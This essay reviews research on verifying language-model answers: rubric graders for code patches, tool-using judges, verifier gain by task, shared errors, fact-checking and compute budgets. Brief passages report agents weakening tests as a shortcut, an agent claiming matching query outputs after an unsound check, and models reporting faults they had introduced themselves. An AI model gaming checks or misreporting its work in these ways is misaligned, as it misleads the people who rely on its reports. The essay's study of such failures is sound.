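The best training reward combined test results with the reader's score. Patches that passed the supplied tests received 1 plus the reader's score, finished patches that failed received only the reader's score, and unfinished attempts lost half a point. After training with this reward, the model solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified on its first attempt, compared with 51.8% when the reward came from tests alone. With the reader alone, progress was faster at first but weaker later, probably because some of its scores were wrong. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work on the command line, a model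 trained with rewards from a poorly calibrated reader scored 15.0%, half the score of a model trained with tests alone.

### Hiding the agent's record

In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) showed their graders only the problem, the final patch and whatever material the method had prepared in advance. Because the graders didn't see the agent's record, they couldn't be misled by its confident remarks.

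In their own method, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the project and writes a checklist, or rubric, typically of about 20 items. The items cover the location and size of the patch, the requirements in the bug report, shortcuts such as weakening tests, and how the program should behave when it runs. Each item has a weight from 1 to 3. GPT-5 then marks which items are met, without running the patch, and the score is the weighted share of items met. In the alternative method, Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes tests instead. Each method chose among 16 patches, written by one of two models.

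| How the patch is chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Most similar to the other patches | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Generated tests | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5 reads the patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5 applies the checklist | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

Here, reading beat running even without the agent's remarks. The generated tests did barely better than picking the patch most similar to the others, which doesn't check correctness. But the comparison was biased toward reading in two ways. First, only the methods that use a model as a grader used GPT-5. Second, the test-based method used only newly written tests, although existing tests had contributed more than generated ones to the combined result in Jain and colleagues' experiment.

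The checklist method also relies on re-derivation, and only its grading step avoids running code. The agent that writes the checklist hasn't seen the patches, so it has to work out what a correct fix would involve, and it can run commands while doing so. For one bug, the checklist required a new method in a particular class, which the agent had found by searching the project. A checklist written from the bug report alone required only that the patch target the right code paths. When the agent had no access to the project, the share of problems solved fell by 4.0 points for one set of patches and 1.4 points for the other.

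The disadvantage is that a correct patch can differ from the fix the agent had in mind. Even the human-written patches that had fixed the bugs scored only 0.82 on average. Raghavendra and colleagues looked at patches that passed the hidden tests but scored below 0.7, and had GPT-5 classify the items these patches failed. It classified 54% of the failed items as useful, most often because the patch missed the underlying cause or an unusual case. The other 46% were redundant, too specific or in conflict with the task.

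One patch for the plotting library Matplotlib shows what tests can miss. Saving certain figures crashed the program because one part of it received no renderer, the component that draws the figure. The patch returned a box of zero size whenever the renderer was missing. It passed all the hidden tests but received a low checklist score.

Raghavendra and colleagues also found that adding the checklist score to the results of generated tests worked better than using either alone, which is consistent with Jain and colleagues' result.

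### Reading the output of someone else's run

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a general model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to score agents' records without extra training or running anything. The model compares two records at a time on a 20-level scale. The method averages all the levels, weighted by the probability the model gives to each, whereas an ordinary judge would report only the most likely level. It repeats the comparison eight times for each of three criteria and selects the record that does best over a series of comparisons.

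On SWE-bench Verified, the verifier chose among three patches for each problem, one each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. These models solved 76.1% of the problems on average. The verifier's choices solved 78.2%, 1.4 points more than the best single model. Choosing a correct patch whenever there was one would have solved 84.4%, so the verifier achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement over the average. On Terminal-Bench, the verifier raised GPT-5.5's score from 83.1% to 86.5%, while perfect choices would have raised it to 92.1%.

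The verifier doesn't run anything itself, but judges evidence the agents produced. Their records already contain test results, error messages and program output, and one of the three criteria is whether the logs and tool output show signs of failure. The earlier distinction between tools that test a claim and tools that only give access to evidence applies here, except that the agent being checked chose the tests.

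A task from Terminal-Bench shows why that matters. An agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. In the successful attempt, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its output with the new query's. In the failed attempt, the agent gave up waiting, copied the database, added indexes to the copy to speed it up, and ran the original query there. It then compared the result with the new query's output on the real database.

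Both agents reported that the outputs matched, but the second comparison was unsound. The query returned only 500 rows, and an index can change which equally ranked rows are included. A program that looked only for a passed check would have treated the two attempts alike. When Gemini 2.5 Flash read the record, its written reasoning reliably identified the problem but often described it as minor. The attempts tied in 88 of 100 trials when it scored them from 1 to 5. With the averaged 20-level scores, the correct attempt scored higher 77 times and the wrong one 23 times.

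### Are comments a surface cue or information?

Comments in a program are notes for human readers and have no effect when it runs. If a judge relied only on what the code does, removing them should make little difference. Jiang and colleagues tested this with 12 judges, each choosing between a program that passed all its tests and one that failed at least one. Removing the comments lowered average accuracy from 70.3% to 69.3%.

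They call the decline significant, but it is only one percentage point. Ten judges became less accurate, by up to 3.1 points. Two became more accurate, including Claude Sonnet 4, which rose from 78.0% to 79.3%. Leaving in the explanation the model wrote around its code raised the judges' average accuracy to 71.4%.

A drop in accuracy after comments are removed doesn't show whether the judges used them as information or as a surface cue. A comment can explain what a line is for, which makes an error easier to find. In version A of the leap-year function, the comment "every fourth year is a leap year" would reveal the mistake. But if tidy comments are more common in correct programs, a judge could also benefit from them without understanding the code.

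Wrong comments provide a better test because they look like accurate ones but carry false information. *Solver to System* (Berman, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) used 32 short programs that simulate heat, waves and fluid flow, each paired with a faulty version. One condition replaced a program's comments with comments from a simulation of different physics. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its extended reasoning switched off, then accepted only 25% of the correct programs, even when it could run them. The newer Gemini 3.7 Flash was hardly affected. Weak judges can therefore rely on a comment over the code, while stronger ones seem to check the comment.

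Jiang and colleagues prompted the general models to write their own solution before judging, so these judges did more than read the code. Judges with extended reasoning did much better than those without, which mostly scored below 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Although its developers had trained it on 89,000 pairs of good and bad programs, the specialized judge AceCodeRM-7B chose the correct repair only 45.6% of the time.

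### The same model before and after running the code

The experiments on patches use different models for reading and for writing tests, so they can't isolate the effect of running the code. Berman and colleagues come closer because they use the same model throughout. The model first judged a simulation by reading it. It then had up to six chances to modify and run the program or analyse its output, after which it could change its verdict. The faults in the simulations were small, such as a plus sign in place of a minus, and the faulty programs still ran.

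Running the code raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 9.3 points when the model didn't use extended reasoning. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had already judged 93% of the programs correctly by reading them, gained 1.9 points. In arithmetic, too, running code helped most when the model reasoned poorly without it. Some of the gain may come from having a second chance to think, because there was no comparison group of models that reconsidered their verdicts without running anything.

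Running a faulty program often shows that something is wrong without showing what. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash detected that a simulation produced invalid numbers but attributed them to the calculation of a shock wave's speed, which was correct. The actual fault was a reversed subtraction elsewhere. Even with extended reasoning, the model identified none of the actual faults in 31% of its correct rejections. Failing to identify the fault matters when someone has to repair the program, but not when they are choosing among patches.

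Testing can also lead a model to report false faults. In early trials, some models rewrote a program to test it, introduced a fault, and then reported that fault as part of the original. Berman and colleagues dealt with this by showing the original code again before the final verdict.

Running a program can even strengthen a wrong verdict. Gemini 3.7 Flash overlooked an extra force in a wave simulation that violated conservation laws. It ran the program, found that the numbers matched its expectations to within a small tolerance, and accepted the simulation, but this check did not test for the extra force.

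## Which kinds of task gain from re-derivation, and which do not?

For bug fixes, running the program and reading it worked equally well in one comparison, and a better-trained reader outperformed running it in another. The differences between kinds of task are larger. Re-derivation helps most when a verifier can settle the result by running something, or when checking an answer takes less work than finding it. It helps less when the answer is a fact that the verifier either remembers or doesn't, and open-ended writing often has no result to re-derive.

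Separate studies of mathematics, software and facts use different models and methods, so comparing their results would not isolate the effect of the task. Two studies avoid this by applying one method to many tasks.

### One judge with tools, several kinds of task

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) added web search and code execution to existing judges that pick the better of two answers. A language model first assesses which tools suit the answers, for instance by checking whether they contain facts that a search could verify. The system then runs a fact checker, a code interpreter or a version of the interpreter for arithmetic. In a final call, a model is given both answers and the tools' reports, and picks one answer. If no tool seems useful, the system uses the existing judge without tools.

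The researchers built three sets of pairs in which they knew the better answer.

- Long factual answers: GPT-4o-mini answered each of 100 questions twice. The researchers put one to three false names, numbers or dates into one answer and corrected any obvious errors in the other. In a pair about the Leaning Tower of Pisa, the worse answer gives the tower nine storeys instead of eight.
- Contest programs: each of 310 competition problems from the APPS collection came with a correct program. The researchers paired it with a program by GPT-4 that failed.
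- Hard word problems: these are the 116 problems from GSM8K that GPT-4o got wrong. Each pair consists of the reference solution and GPT-4o's wrong one.

The table shows how often a judge chose the better answer. Guessing would score 50%. With the simple prompt, the judge only has to say which text is better. With the Arena-Hard prompt, the judge gets detailed instructions and writes its own answer first. RewardMATH is an existing set of mathematics problems with correct and incorrect solutions.

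| Pairs | Judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest programs | Simple prompt, GPT-3.5 | 31% | 71% |
| Contest programs | Arena-Hard prompt, GPT-4o | 38% | 72% |
| Long factual answers | Simple prompt, GPT-4o | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | Arena-Hard prompt, GPT-4o | 78% | 80% |
| RewardMATH | Simple prompt, GPT-4o | 75% | 93% |
| RewardMATH | Arena-Hard prompt, GPT-4o | 88% | 93% |

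On contest programs, every judge without tools did worse than guessing, choosing the correct program in 26% to 42% of pairs. A judge that couldn't tell the programs apart would score 50%, so these judges must have responded to something that went with the wrong answer. All the wrong programs came from GPT-4 and none of the right ones did. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the judges preferred text resembling what they would write themselves. Running a program gives evidence that doesn't depend on who wrote it. Some of the Arena-Hard judge's 34-point gain from tools therefore comes from overcoming a bias that lowers scores on this set of pairs. With tools, that judge scored about 22 points above guessing.

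The two rows for factual answers differ mainly in the judge's score without tools. With tools, the judge scored about 80% in both cases because it hardly ever fell back on the ordinary prompt. But the Arena-Hard prompt reached 78% without any search, so better instructions could provide most of the improvement that search brought to the simple prompt. Non-expert human annotators agreed with the labels 77% of the time when they didn't call a tie.

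On the hard word problems, the judges with tools scored only about 56%, and the Arena-Hard judge, which had no tools, beat all of them. This is probably due in large part to how the problems were selected. GPT-4o had failed every one, so a GPT-4o judge that solves them again is likely to repeat its mistakes.

Some disputes also weren't about arithmetic. In one problem, a lemon tree costs $90 to plant and earns $7.50 a year after expenses, and the question is how many years pass before its owner starts earning money. Both solutions calculate 90 ÷ 7.5 = 12, and an interpreter would confirm that division. GPT-4o answered 12, but the reference answer is 13, because after 12 years the owner has only recovered the cost. The tools helped with both prompts on RewardMATH, which wasn't restricted to GPT-4o's failures.

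On easy programming problems, the ordinary GPT-4 judges were right more than 97% of the time, and tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 points. Findeis and colleagues suspect that noise from code execution caused the drop. Since tools could add less than three points, a few faulty tests can outweigh any improvement.

Tools alone did not produce the gains. When GPT-4o received a code interpreter and web search through OpenAI's standard interface, without the surrounding steps, it did no better on any of the four sets tested. TIR-Judge's base model gained almost nothing overall from tools until it was trained to use them.

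The researchers also inspected 30 cases in which the judge used tools and chose wrongly. These cases came from general chat and safety questions, where the tools seldom apply, so they don't explain the errors on programs, facts or word problems. The ordinary judge was also wrong in 18 of the 30, so the tools can have turned a correct verdict into a wrong one in at most 12. In 9 cases, including 6 of those 18, the system had picked an unsuitable tool. Typically, it fact-checked two replies to a harmful request and preferred the more accurate one, although the right choice was the reply that refused.

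All of the judges ran on older models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4-Turbo or GPT-4o. A current model would solve most of the word problems and may be less biased toward GPT-4's programs, or not biased at all. The ranking of tasks by how much they gain from re-derivation is more likely to hold for current models than the size of any gain.

### When checking takes less work than solving

Lu and colleagues covered more tasks without using tools. They tested 37 open models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks, and based most of their verifier analysis on the 21 models trained beyond the base stage. Verifier gain (precision minus the solver's accuracy) was higher on school and competition mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than on commonsense questions, graduate-level science and broad academic knowledge. Competition mathematics was an exception to the general trend, possibly because some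 models' training data included similar problems.

The verifiers reasoned in writing before each verdict. Their prompt included instructions to consider whether the answer was accurate and the reasoning sound, but no instruction to solve the problem again. A verifier might have re-solved the Sudoku, tested the finished grid or only read it. The experiment therefore shows which tasks are easier to verify, but not whether re-derivation caused the gain.

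Lu and colleagues attribute part of the pattern to the difference in work between solving and checking. Filling in a Sudoku may take many trials, but checking a finished grid requires confirming only that each of the 9 rows, 9 columns and 9 boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 and that the original digits are unchanged. Solving a large grid takes far more work than checking it, but Lu and colleagues' grids had only 12 empty cells, so solving them again wouldn't have taken much longer than checking them.

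Satisfiability problems show the same gap, with an important exception. Each problem gives a formula, and the task is to find true or false values for its variables that make the formula true. Take this one:

$$(a \text{ or } b) \text{ and } (\text{not } a \text{ or } b) \text{ and } (a \text{ or not } b)$$

If the candidate answer makes *a* and *b* both true, the verifier substitutes the values and checks that each bracket holds. Adding a fourth bracket, (not *a* or not *b*), leaves no assignment that works. If a solver correctly reports this, the verifier has no values to substitute and must rule out all four assignments. With 20 variables, there are more than a million. Clever methods can often shorten the search, but no known method always does.

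Lu and colleagues' formulas had two to eight variables and always had a solution, so no verifier had to check a claim that a formula had no solution. Some were also very easy. In the example they print, the variable *d* appears in all six brackets, so making *d* true makes the whole formula true.

#### A shortcut for matrix products

Multiplying two matrices (square grids of numbers) was another of the nine tasks. For large matrices, a verifier can check the product with a shortcut that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. The verifier multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of zeros and ones instead of working out the whole product. Lu and colleagues write that checking a product offers no shortcut comparable to Sudoku's, but for large matrices this one is comparable.

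Suppose a solver claims that *A* times *B* is *C*, where

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}4&6\\10&13\end{pmatrix}$$

The 13 should be 12. The verifier picks a random list *r*, calculates *Br*, multiplies the result by *A*, and compares the product with *Cr*. There are four possible lists.

| *r* | *Br* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Result |
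|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Match |
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | Match |
| (0, 1) | (0, 3) | (6, 12) | (6, 13) | Mismatch |
| (1, 1) | (2, 4) | (10, 22) | (10, 23) | Mismatch |

Half of the lists expose this error, and at least half expose the error in any wrong product. Suppose the entry in row *i* and column *j* of *C* is wrong. Switching the *j*-th number in any list from 0 to 1, or from 1 to 0, changes the difference between *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* in row *i* by the error in that entry, so the difference can't be zero both before and after. All the lists can be paired this way, and at least one list in each pair gives a mismatch.

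A correct product always passes, and a wrong one passes ten independent tests with probability at most 1 in 1,024. In the report's terms, the true acceptance rate is 1 and the false acceptance rate is below 0.001. The test is a form of re-derivation because it computes *A*(*Br*) without using *C*, but it re-derives much less than the full product.

How much computation the test saves depends on the size of the matrices. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications. One test takes a million, plus some additions, because multiplying a matrix by zeros and ones requires only addition. For the 4-by-4 matrices in Lu and colleagues' experiment, the full product takes 64 multiplications and ten tests take 160, so a verifier might as well calculate the product again.

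#### Partial checks and unused verdicts

Some quick checks are less thorough. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) give the example of a calculator that reports 4 × 28 + 15 as 137 instead of 127. The last digit must be 7, since 4 × 8 ends in 2 and 2 + 5 is 7. Checking that digit would reject 138 but not 137. Repeating the check wouldn't help, because it misses every error that is a multiple of ten. Repeating Freivalds' test does help, because it chooses a new list each time and at least one possible list will expose any given error.

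Kawada and Kellis also show that a model can check an answer correctly and then ignore the result. They asked 12 models to judge proposed answers and, in separate trials, to solve the same problems after seeing those answers. When solving logic problems, models used proposals they had correctly rejected as judges in 93% to 100% of cases. Tasks that are easy to check can therefore still go wrong if the model is left to act on its own verdict. Automatically discarding rejected answers avoids this.

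### When the verifier makes the solver's mistakes

Even a task suited to re-derivation may gain little from it if the solver and verifier make the same errors. Lu and colleagues found that gains were smallest when a model checked its own solutions, larger when it checked those of other models in its family, and largest when it checked those of models from other families. They also measured how similar two models' solutions were, using numerical representations of the text. The more similar the solutions, the more often one model accepted the other's wrong answers. When the models came from different families, the gain also fell as similarity rose.

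This is a correlation, and models with similar solutions may be alike in other ways, such as strength. Jin and colleagues ran a more direct test on medical images. Each of six models judged wrong answers from all six, with the source of each answer hidden. After adjustment for how readily each verifier accepts answers and how convincing each model's errors are in general, the odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. A verifier that accepts half of other models' errors would therefore accept 70% to 90% of its own.

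In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the strongest solvers, the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, gained almost nothing from checking themselves, possibly because they had already done so while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', compared with 1% to 2% for two older families. These phrases don't prove that any checking took place, but if it did, a second round would have had fewer errors left to find. The training that made models better solvers also made them better at verifying other families' solutions.

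Re-derivation can do badly on medical images when the verifier repeats the solver's errors. Jin and colleagues compared an ordinary check with blind re-solving on five sets of questions. The ordinary check accepted 68% to 76% of wrong answers, and blind re-solving accepted 83% to 95%. A verifier can test an equation by substitution, but to check which organ looks abnormal, it usually has to examine the same image again with the same visual ability.

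The ordinary check seems to have made little use of the image's details either. The researchers replaced each image with the most similar other image used for the same kind of question. The verifier still accepted 66% of the wrong answers it had accepted before and 70% of the right ones. If it had been matching answers to details in the image, it should have rejected many more of the right answers after the swap.

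Their remedy, MirageCheck, builds on the narrow visual check described earlier, but has the model decide which answer the observation supports instead of applying a fixed rule. On PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, the three methods had these rates:

| Method | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision if half are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary check | 81% | 74% | 0.52 |
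| Blind re-solving | 93% | 83% | 0.53 |
| MirageCheck | 57% | 32% | 0.64 |

Blind re-solving was no more selective than the ordinary check; it accepted more correct and incorrect answers alike. MirageCheck was more selective but failed to accept over two fifths of the correct answers, and on MedXpert-QA, a harder set, its verdicts were barely better than guessing. The models tested were small open ones, and a larger one might extract more information from the images.

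### Facts have to be looked up

A verifier can recalculate 84 − 25, but it can't work out the year a war began from the question "When did this war begin?" Without tools, it can only "re-derive" such a fact by trying to recall it again, and if that fails, reasoning can't supply the answer.

Re-derivation can help with factual questions. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had a model draft an answer, write questions to test it, answer those questions and revise the draft. If the draft lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, for example, the model might ask where she was born. If it answers that question separately, it may say Chicago, which contradicts the draft.

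The researchers tried this with Llama 65B on requests for lists of people with a given profession and birthplace. Only 17% of the names in the original answers were correct. The share rose to 29% when the model wrote and answered the questions with access to its draft, and to 36% when it answered them without that access. The lists from this last version were much shorter. Wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68 per list, but correct ones also fell by about a third, from 0.59 to 0.38.

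Hiding the draft keeps the model from copying its mistake, but it can't correct something false that the model has learned. The verifier needs an outside source for that. In 2024, Wei and colleagues introduced a verifier that uses one, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE). As Findeis and colleagues describe it, a language model splits an answer into single facts and rewrites each to make sense alone, for example by replacing "it" with "the Leaning Tower of Pisa". SAFE then drops facts irrelevant to the question, searches the web for the rest, and uses the model to judge whether the results support each one.

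Findeis and colleagues' fact checker follows these steps but keeps the irrelevant facts, since a false statement makes an answer worse even when it's irrelevant. By default, it runs up to three searches per fact. It doesn't check whether the pages it finds are reliable, so a mistake that many websites repeat would pass the check.

#### Recognizing a fact and recalling it

A model can sometimes recognize a correct fact that it cannot recall. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked GPT-5.4 for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, and it answered correctly 50% of the time. When shown a score and asked whether it was right, the model accepted 80% of the correct scores and rejected 88% of the altered ones.

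Here, judging a candidate by recognition works better than re-deriving the answer from memory. A blind re-solver that recalls half of the scores would accept only about half of the correct candidates. Even if it never accepted a wrong one, it would be right 75% of the time on an even mix of correct and wrong candidates, compared with 84% for recognition.

If a solver were also right half the time, these rates would give a verifier gain of 37 points, which seems to conflict with the low gains that Lu and colleagues found for knowledge questions. The difference is probably due to how the wrong candidates were produced. Davidson and colleagues altered the true scores, whereas Lu and colleagues took wrong answers from other models, which may share the verifier's false beliefs. Even on stock-price questions, where GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were each right more than 90% of the time, the two models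 failed on the same questions over twice as often as expected by chance.

Raising the models' reasoning effort barely changed how often they recalled these facts or how well they judged them overall, though it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements. In mathematics, by contrast, longer reasoning lets a verifier work out a result.

A model that judges whether an answer is right may accept one that is out of date. Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and then on new versions with a different answer. The models gave the new answer and almost never the old one when asked for the cure, but they accepted both when asked whether each was right. In this case, re-deriving the answer would expose an outdated candidate.

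Large commercial models show a similar confusion. When asked which song held a given place in the American charts in a certain week, they were less likely to reject a song that had held that place a week earlier or later than they were to reject a random song from the top ten. A model can't tell one week from the next by how familiar a song seems, but checking the chart for that week would settle the question.

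### Different checks within one field

Questions within one field can call for very different checks. In *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI*, Jullien, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave models a short clinical text and a statement, and asked whether the text supports the statement, contradicts it or does neither. They wrote 80 questions from templates, 20 for each of four types of reasoning. A verifier without tools then checked each solution for unsupported facts and departures from the procedure for that type of reasoning.

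In a question about cause and effect, a trial report lists only mild side effects, and the statement to be checked calls the drug effective and well tolerated. The verifier has nothing to calculate and only needs to read carefully enough to notice that the report contains no results about effectiveness.

In a question about combined factors, the verifier checks a statement that an elderly patient with leukaemia who receives 120 mg/m² of fludarabine daily for 14 days will go into remission and live longer. This sounds plausible because fludarabine is a normal treatment for the disease, but the standard dose is 25 mg/m² daily for five days. The patient would receive almost five times the daily dose and more than thirteen times the total. The verifier can check this by looking up the standard dose and calculating the two ratios.

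The verifiers' reported accuracy varied widely by type of question. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was 98.0% on cause and effect, 81.2% on risk, 79.7% on conflicting evidence and 49.1% on combined factors. Jullien and colleagues conclude that models can reliably detect faulty reasoning even when they struggle to reason correctly themselves.

The figures don't support that conclusion. For every model and type of question, the verifier's accuracy equals that of the solver's first answers. A verifier that approved everything would produce the same result and add nothing to accuracy. A later step revised some solutions, so the verifiers did object to some, but the revisions never raised accuracy in the published results and sometimes lowered it. DeepSeek R1's accuracy on risk questions fell from 100% to 50% in a version where the researchers had told it the question's type. The study is better evidence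 of differences in how hard clinical questions are to solve than of differences in how hard they are to verify.

### What is left to check in open-ended writing

Re-derivation needs a result that a second attempt should reproduce, such as the solution to an equation. It doesn't work for judging the quality of writing. Two people who write eulogies for the same person will produce different texts, and the difference doesn't show that either is wrong. A verifier that wrote its own eulogy and compared it with each candidate would reject them all.

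Parts of a text may still have results that can be re-derived. A program can count words or confirm that a letter is all in capitals, as in the TIR-Judge example. A search can check dates, names and quotations. A close reader can work out that a character who is 12 in one chapter cannot be 15 a month later. These checks don't establish which text is better, because a dull text may pass them all while a better one fails a word limit.

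On tasks with no exact check, such as creative writing, the verifier gives an opinion. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that using such a verifier to choose among creative texts raises their expected quality but can't guarantee a correct result the way an exact check would. Judging is still useful, because recognizing a good story is generally easier than writing one. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) adds that when the label depends on human preference, different people can label the same answer differently. If 70% of readers prefer one ending and 30% the other, no verdict can agree with more than 70% of them, however much the verifier recalculates.

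Developers often replace a single opinion with a rubric, like the checklists for grading patches. This makes the questions narrower, but the judge still has to interpret them. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports two common errors in research and programming tasks. Judges sometimes treat partial evidence as meeting a whole requirement, and sometimes add demands the rubric doesn't contain, such as particular wording. For example, if an item requires a report to compare the costs of three treatments, a judge might pass a report that gives only two costs, or fail a full comparison for not using a table.

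A second judge might catch such errors, but the evidence on whether judges err independently is mixed. In the same study, the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on average in research tasks and 20.6% in programming. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and decision models, another kind of judge. The judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels, and the language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident mistakes.

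The two findings may be compatible. Suppose overlap means the number of items both judges get wrong divided by the number at least one gets wrong. If each judge is wrong on 20% of items and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% and at least one is wrong on 36%, so the overlap is 11%. If each is wrong on 30%, the overlap is 18%. An overlap of 16% to 21% can therefore reflect either independent or correlated errors, depending on how often each judge is wrong.

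## What does re-derivation cost, and when is the computation better spent elsewhere?

Even on a task that suits re-derivation, the computation used for checking could go elsewhere, usually to self-consistency, which means sampling more solutions and taking the most common answer. On small compute budgets, self-consistency has generally worked better than having a model write out checks. Written checks have been worthwhile on large budgets and hard problems, and they can also be worthwhile when accepting a wrong answer would have serious consequences.

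### What a check costs

Processing text usually takes most of the computation, and a written check can be longer than the solution. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) allowed 1,024 tokens for a solution and 2,048 for a check by a verifier they had trained. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) tested a system that uses far more computation. It rewrites a solution as separate steps, has language models judge each one, and declines to answer if the solution doesn't pass. On graduate-level science questions, it wrote an average of 44,761 tokens per problem, compared with 5,284 for a single solution. It also read 71,628 tokens, compared with 795, presumably because each model call has to include the relevant material again.

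Other checks take very little computation. *Opt-Verifier* (2026) describes a system that turns word problems into mathematical optimization problems. Its two checks use about 300 to 660 tokens each, fewer than formulating the problem or writing the code. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, trained a small model that returns only a score. Scoring 32 solutions took 2% of the computation that a 32-billion-parameter solver used to write them. Having a verifier as large as the solver write one check of each solution took over 50% more computation than writing the solutions.

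The differences in delay are even larger, because a model can read a whole text at once but has to write it one token at a time. On a single graphics processor, Montgomery and colleagues' solver took 24 minutes to write the 32 solutions. Scoring them took less than two seconds, while checking each one twice in writing took 57 minutes. Tool calls add the program's running time. In the database task described earlier, the valid check meant waiting five minutes for the original query to run.

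Some checks also need a lot of preparation. Developers interviewed for *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025) said that formal verification of software often fails a cost-benefit analysis, partly because someone has to annotate the code and repair the proofs whenever it changes. Language models now write long formal proofs, so this work has probably become easier. A trained verifier needs labelled examples, and may need new ones when the solvers improve and start making different mistakes.

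### A budget for solutions and checks

If a system writes *S* solutions and checks each one *V* times, its total cost is

$$\text{cost} = S \times (c_s + V \times c_v)$$

where *c*ₛ is the cost of a solution and *c*ᵥ the cost of a check. Suppose a solution takes 1,000 tokens and a written check 2,000. Sixteen solutions with four checks each cost 16 × (1,000 + 4 × 2,000) = 144,000 tokens, of which only 16,000 go into solutions. The same budget would pay for 144 unchecked solutions, or for 141 solutions with a score that costs the equivalent of 20 tokens each.

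The best option depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. If the solver is right 40% of the time and its wrong answers are scattered, a vote among 16 solutions will usually pick the right answer, so checking adds little. On a harder problem, the solver might give the right answer 10% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time. More votes would make that wrong answer more certain to win.

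A verifier that accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones can reverse that result. Out of 100 solutions, it would keep about nine with the right answer and three with the common wrong one. But if the verifier tended to make the same mistake and accepted the common wrong answer more than 30% of the time, the wrong answer would still outnumber the right one.

### Written checks against voting

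Singhi and colleagues compared the two uses of a compute budget by having one model both solve the problems and check the solutions. The system scored each solution by averaging *V* checks and chose the one with the highest score. On MATH, Llama-3.1-8B with 32 checks per solution matched voting while generating only a quarter as many solutions. But each solution with 32 checks took as much compute as 65 unchecked ones, so checking used about 16 times as much compute in total.

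Across the numbers of checks they tried, the verifier needed 8 times the computation to match voting. It needed 128 times the computation to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. Voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions, which is why checking eventually overtook it. The pattern was similar for other models and problems:

| Model | Verifier | Problems | Computation to match voting | Best gain over voting | Computation for that gain |
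|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Trained | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Trained | AIME 2024 | 16× | Almost 100% | 256× |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Trained | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Prompted | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Prompted | GPQA (science) | Not given | 2.5% | 256× |
| QwQ-32B | Prompted | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

Many of these gains amount to very few problems. The MATH tests used 128 problems, so a 3.8% gain is at most five problems, and a 2.5% gain on the 64 science questions is at most two. The near-doubling on AIME 2024 is more impressive, although a small model like Llama-3.1-8B solves few of those problems to begin with. Checking also helped more on harder problems within MATH, where it beat voting by up to 30% on the most difficult level.

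QwQ-32B, the only model in the table trained for extended reasoning, needed the least additional computation to beat voting. Better verifiers also reduce the computation needed for checking. For Llama-3.1-8B, the trained verifier needed as little as one-sixteenth of the computation that the prompted one did to reach the same accuracy.

Singhi and colleagues also worked out how to divide a growing budget *C* between solutions and checks. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, the best number of solutions grew as *C*^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as *C*^0.39. With ten times the budget, a system should write about 3.7 times as many solutions and run about 2.5 times as many checks on each.

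### Cheap scores and a closer match

Later work found that a small compute budget is better spent combining voting with a score that takes little computation. On AIME 2025, Montgomery and colleagues' solver was right 51.9% of the time on its first attempt and 66.6% of the time when it took a vote over 32 attempts. Choosing the solution with the highest score did worse than voting, at 60.8%, because a single wrong solution can get the highest score. Combining the two methods, by averaging the scores for each answer and penalizing answers that few solutions gave, raised accuracy to 69.1%.

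This combination beat written checks when total computation was at most about what it takes to generate 35 solutions, even when the written checks used their best setting of two per solution. Written checks did better with more computation. The result favors reading over re-derivation when computation is scarce, but the comparison also varied model size, since the scorer had 1.5 billion parameters and the written verifier had 32 billion. Also, nobody measured how much re-derivation the written checks did.

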